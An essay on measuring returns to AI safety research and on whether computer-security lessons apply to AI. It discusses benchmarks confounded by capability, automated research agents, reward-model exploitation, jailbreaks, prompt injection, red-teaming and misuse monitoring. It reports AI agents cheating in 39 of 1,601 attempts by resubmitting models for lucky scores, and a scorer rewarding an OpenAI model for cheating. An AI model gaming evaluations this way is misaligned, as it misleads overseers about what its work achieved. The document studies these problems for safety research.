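Measuring the returns to safety research requires a measure of safety, but many of the available tests mostly measure general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score worse on the safety test.

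| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

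A company that doubles its safety staff may see its models' TruthfulQA score rise from 50 to 70. If the new model would have scored 65 anyway because it is larger, the extra staff contributed 5 points, and crediting them with all 20 would overestimate the return fourfold. The sycophancy test can lead to an underestimate instead, because if larger models flatter their users more, the staff may have done a lot of successful work even when the score stays level.

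These correlations come from 2024 models and don't prove that capability caused the higher scores, since the companies with the best models may also have done the most safety training. A test that tracks capability can still measure something worth having, but researchers can't use it to tell what safety research added unless they separate that from the effect of capability.

Researchers have since found ways to do that. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. Meng and colleagues instead compared the same model before and after safety training, so any gain couldn't come from using a bigger model.

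### Automated safety researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do safety research. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and bias, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and trying training methods, and sharing the results. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and any method that significantly reduced the small model's general abilities was disqualified.

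The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed, combined across three to five tests. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. Most gains persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, not counting the chips used for training. The human researchers received $150 an hour.

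Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test it and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities, which suggests a first attempt is often a poor guide to what a researcher could achieve with practice.

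The study shows that attempts at some kinds of safety research have become very cheap, but not how fast the returns to further attempts fall. If the agents' methods varied at random around a fixed average, the best of 10 would lie about 1.5 standard deviations above it, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase would add less than the last. The agents probably did better than this by learning from each other. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from sharing results on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%, though this was a single run.

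In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on safety, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the unfinished version had already received some safety training, and the test covered only the same ten failures.

Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might have gone undetected more often.

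In all ten failures, the agents could test whether a method worked. For much of safety research, no such test exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on such problems could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI notice. Counting this flawed research as progress would make the returns look high when they were low or negative. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and safety research might fall behind capabilities research, where feedback comes sooner.

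### How much work is left?

A few people have tried to estimate how much work it would take to make advanced AI safe by comparing it with past projects. One such estimate, which relied on language models for most of its figures, puts the work on steam-engine safety between 1700 and 1900 at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and the rocketry that led to the Moon landings at about 3.5 million. It puts the work on AI safety so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, and the guess is that the job is 10% to 20% done.

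Each of these figures is rough, and the last is little more than a hunch. Calculating a total from them also requires an assumption about returns. If 10,000 person-years have been done so far, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000 if progress is proportional to effort, and 250,000 to one million if it grows with the square root of effort. Using the full range of estimates for the work done so far, the total could be anywhere from 18,000 person-years, about as much as steam-engine safety took, to 2.7 million, not far short of what the Moon landings took. And if the problem depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, counting person-years won't help much in predicting when it will be solved.

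## Which lessons from other fields carry over to AI?

Comparing AI safety with steam engines or Moon landings is useful only if the work is similar in kind. Researchers have argued most about the comparison with computer security. If that comparison is sound, developers should expect attackers to adapt to every defence and distrust a safeguard that has only passed ordinary tests. Applying these habits when the comparison is wrong could lead developers to reject methods that would have worked.

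### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer mailed in a card with an address, and the company sent the ants there. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He argues that engineers think about how to make a thing work, while security people think about how to make it fail.

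Good engineers also plan for failure. Pat Cahalan wrote in a comment on the essay that they mostly plan for unintelligent failures, such as floods and lightning, while security people plan for failures that somebody causes on purpose. He added that unintelligent failures are often far more common.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent pessimist about AI, took up the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. He imagines a program that accepts 1,000 bytes of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and 10^100 of these make it misbehave. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would practically never hit one, but someone who understands the program might find one quickly. Yudkowsky thinks the search matters more than any intent to do harm, because any process that selects for unusual states can find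 the rare bad ones.

Yudkowsky also prefers removing assumptions to adding safeguards. A nervous programmer encrypts the file of users' passwords, hides the key, then encrypts that key and hides the second one. Each step adds code that may contain the flaw an attacker needs. It is better to store only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can check a login against but cannot turn back into the password. The passwords are then much safer if somebody reads the file. Yudkowsky accepts extra layers as backups if they don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack.

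### Models that check other models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) explains why this could matter even without an outside attacker. Many safety proposals use a helper model to train or check the main one. In RLHF, for example, people are too slow to rate every answer, so developers train a helper to predict their ratings and then train the main model to score well with the helper. If the helper wrongly gives some bad answers high scores, training pushes the main model towards those answers. Such helpers have given high scores to gibberish, so developers also penalise the main model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

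FAR.AI rated the risk of exploitation by judgement rather than measurement. It rated the risk as high for RLHF and debate, and as low to medium for training a model to imitate people and for tools that only inspect a model.

More capable helpers may not solve the problem. FAR.AI trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent used less than 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo and won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. A later opponent won 76% even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, though about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. FAR.AI had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they are built to resist an opponent. It put the chance that nobody ever solves this kind of vulnerability at 35%, and favoured safety methods that still work when a helper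 fails, which is close to Yudkowsky's advice about passwords.

### Is training an adversary?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that machine learning is too strange for analogies with security or rocketry to be much use. Developers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks and add the changes together to get one model that is good at several. Doubling a model's size or its training data usually causes no serious problems, whereas doubling a rocket's fuel tanks at random would make it explode.

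These examples show that models tolerate changes that weren't chosen to make them fail, but they handle deliberate attacks much less well. For example, an attacker can make an ordinary image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it slightly. Yudkowsky's example shows the same gap between random and deliberate inputs.

Pope's main argument is that training has no adversary. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But a technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time should keep doing so, because the training process doesn't change to defeat it. Pope accepts that users attack finished models, but points out that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. He adds that torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, and we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He thinks it matters more whether an AI steers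 away from situations that would corrupt it.

FAR.AI's argument about helpers is a partial answer to Pope's, because a training process can exploit a flaw without intending to. This happened when a scorer rewarded OpenAI's research model for cheating. Pope seems right that training isn't hostile, but wrong if he concludes that flaws will stay hidden. His argument is more convincing for methods that imitate good examples than for methods that maximize a score.

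If developers trained 100 models with a technique that works 99% of the time, and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one model had bad values would be 63%. That might be acceptable if they could find and repair the bad model, but not if a single failure were irreversible, as Yudkowsky claims in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Pope suggests getting closer to 100% by training several models and having them check each other. This is another use of defence in depth, and it works only to the extent that the models have different faults.

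Pope also objects that alignment researchers, unlike security researchers, often can't tell when they have broken something. In one case, a researcher built an artificial example in which a self-reinforcing pattern took over the training process. About two and a half years later, another researcher made the example slightly more realistic, using 1,000 dimensions instead of 16, and got very different results. People disagreed about what either experiment meant for real models. Pope sees this as a reason not to borrow security's habits. It could equally be a reason to expect slower progress than in security, since researchers who can't tell when they have broken something will also struggle to tell when they have fixed it.

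### Raising the attacker's cost

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, accepts more of the comparison. He expects AI safety to need many layers of defence instead of one brilliant idea, and argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that detecting misuse matters more than refusing it. An attacker who is refused can keep trying until one attempt works, but each attempt gives a monitor another chance to catch them. If each query carried an independent 5% chance of detection, an attacker who needed 100 queries would have a 0.6% chance of finishing unnoticed. Detection also requires somebody to act on the alarm, and OpenAI's staff failed to do so in June 2026.

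Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, concludes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that the work of securing AI will never be complete. If a language model has any chance of giving a particular answer, some prompt will draw it out. The team therefore aims to make attacks cost more than attackers would gain from them.

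Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", in which a red team attacks a model, the developers repair it, and the team attacks the repaired version, until the model withstands a wide range of attacks. Since repairs can introduce new risks, they think repeated cycles may work better than a single round. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 language models.

The economic argument is plausible. At the prices FAR.AI found in July 2026, an attacker who expected to gain $1,000 from a universal jailbreak would look for one in Grok 4.5 but not in GPT-5.6 Sol. But a government might pay far more, and a higher price doesn't prevent accidents. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who wasn't looking for it.

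Bullwinkel and colleagues also predict that prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI reads, will become much better controlled, as buffer overflows have since the early 2000s. Developers controlled those memory errors partly through repeated repair, but also by using memory-safe languages, which prevent most of them from the start. Language models have no equivalent protection, and they still cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from a stranger's. Until someone finds one, the prediction is a hope, and Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output.

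### One line of code or billions of numbers

Repeated repair works best when each repair doesn't affect anything else. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a malicious file and possibly reach the service's internal network. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, and did not have to change the AI model.

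A fix can be even smaller. The developer who completed the XFS patch in Linux changed the type of one variable. The change might still cause trouble, but a reviewer can search for every place where the program uses that variable and check each one.

Retraining a model changes many of its internal numbers, called weights, at once, and each weight helps produce answers on many subjects. Suppose a toy model gives each request a danger score, multiplies it by a weight w, and refuses if the result is above 1. With w = 1, it answers a disguised request for bomb instructions that scores 0.9. Its developer raises w to 1.2, which brings the result to 1.08, so the model refuses. But the model now also refuses a question about how to "kill" a computer process, which scores 0.85, because that result rises to 1.02. In an ordinary program, the developer could have added a rule for the first request alone.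 A real model has billions of weights, and nobody can list the subjects each one affects.

Developers can avoid some of this by putting a filter outside the model, which they can change or remove without altering the model. Pope's example of adding and subtracting training changes suggests that more precise edits inside a model are also possible. But the side effects measured so far in AI defences show that such precision is hard to achieve.

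### Five properties compared

The table compares the fields by five properties that could explain why safeguards cause trouble or progress is slow. Entries marked "measured" are based on counts or experiments. The rest, including the whole bottom row, are inferences from how the systems work.

| Field | Is there an adversary? | Can people specify correct behaviour? | Can they confine a fix to one part? | Does the attack surface grow with capability? | Can they study and correct failures before they recur? |
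|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Rarely | Mostly | Often | Little | Yes, but there are few accidents to learn from |
| Aircraft | Rarely | Mostly | Often | Somewhat, as software takes over more tasks | Usually |
| Software | Yes | In part | Usually (measured) | Yes, with each new feature | Usually |
| Cryptography | Yes | Yes, for the mathematics | In programs, but not if the mathematics fails | Not with longer keys | Yes, except for messages already stolen |
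| AI models | Among users; disputed in training | Only for narrow tasks | Seldom inside the model (measured) | Often (measured for encoded requests) | So far; disputed for much stronger AI |
| **An unfavourable answer predicts** | **Both more side effects and slower progress** | **Mainly slower progress** | **Both** | **Slower progress** | **Slower progress** |

Five fields are too few to show which properties matter most, particularly as AI has an unfavourable or disputed answer for all five.

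Adversaries slow progress by adapting. They also make some side effects harmful, because a leak through timing or refusals does no harm until somebody uses it. But side effects can also do harm without an adversary, as they did when safety plates came loose in the Fermi 1 reactor.

Without a specification like seL4's, developers can't know when a repair is complete. Barak wants AI systems to follow detailed written rules and fill any gaps with what ordinary people would consider reasonable, but he concedes that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same difficulty in practice. An ordinary security flaw is usually reproducible and easy to explain, but when a prompt produces a harmful answer, the team often can't say why or how likely it is to happen again, and people may disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

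If developers can't confine a fix to the flaw it targets, it can damage something else. Progress is also slower, because they have to test the whole model again after each fix, and a later fix may undo an earlier one.

When a model learns to understand a new kind of input, such as encoded requests, attackers gain another way to target it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger Phi-3 models also followed instructions better, which may have made them easier to jailbreak. Defenders then have to protect new openings while still repairing old ones. A longer cryptographic key, by contrast, makes an attacker's search harder without giving the system any new capabilities.

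People disagree most about whether developers will be able to learn from failures. Aviation did, but Barak notes that deaths per kilometre flown took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. He doubts that AI developers have that long, and they have no single outcome to count, such as a safe landing. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a harsher comparison, with a Mars probe, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Steven Adler's review explains, engineers can only approximate the conditions of a landing until the craft enters the planet's atmosphere, when it is too late to change the design. Barak, however, expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of today's, so that tests on current models remain useful.

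The failures of 2026 fit Barak's view better, since developers and outside investigators could study them afterwards. These failures can't settle the disagreement, which is about systems much stronger than any that have failed so far. OpenAI also had two months of warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, so being able to study a failure doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it in time.
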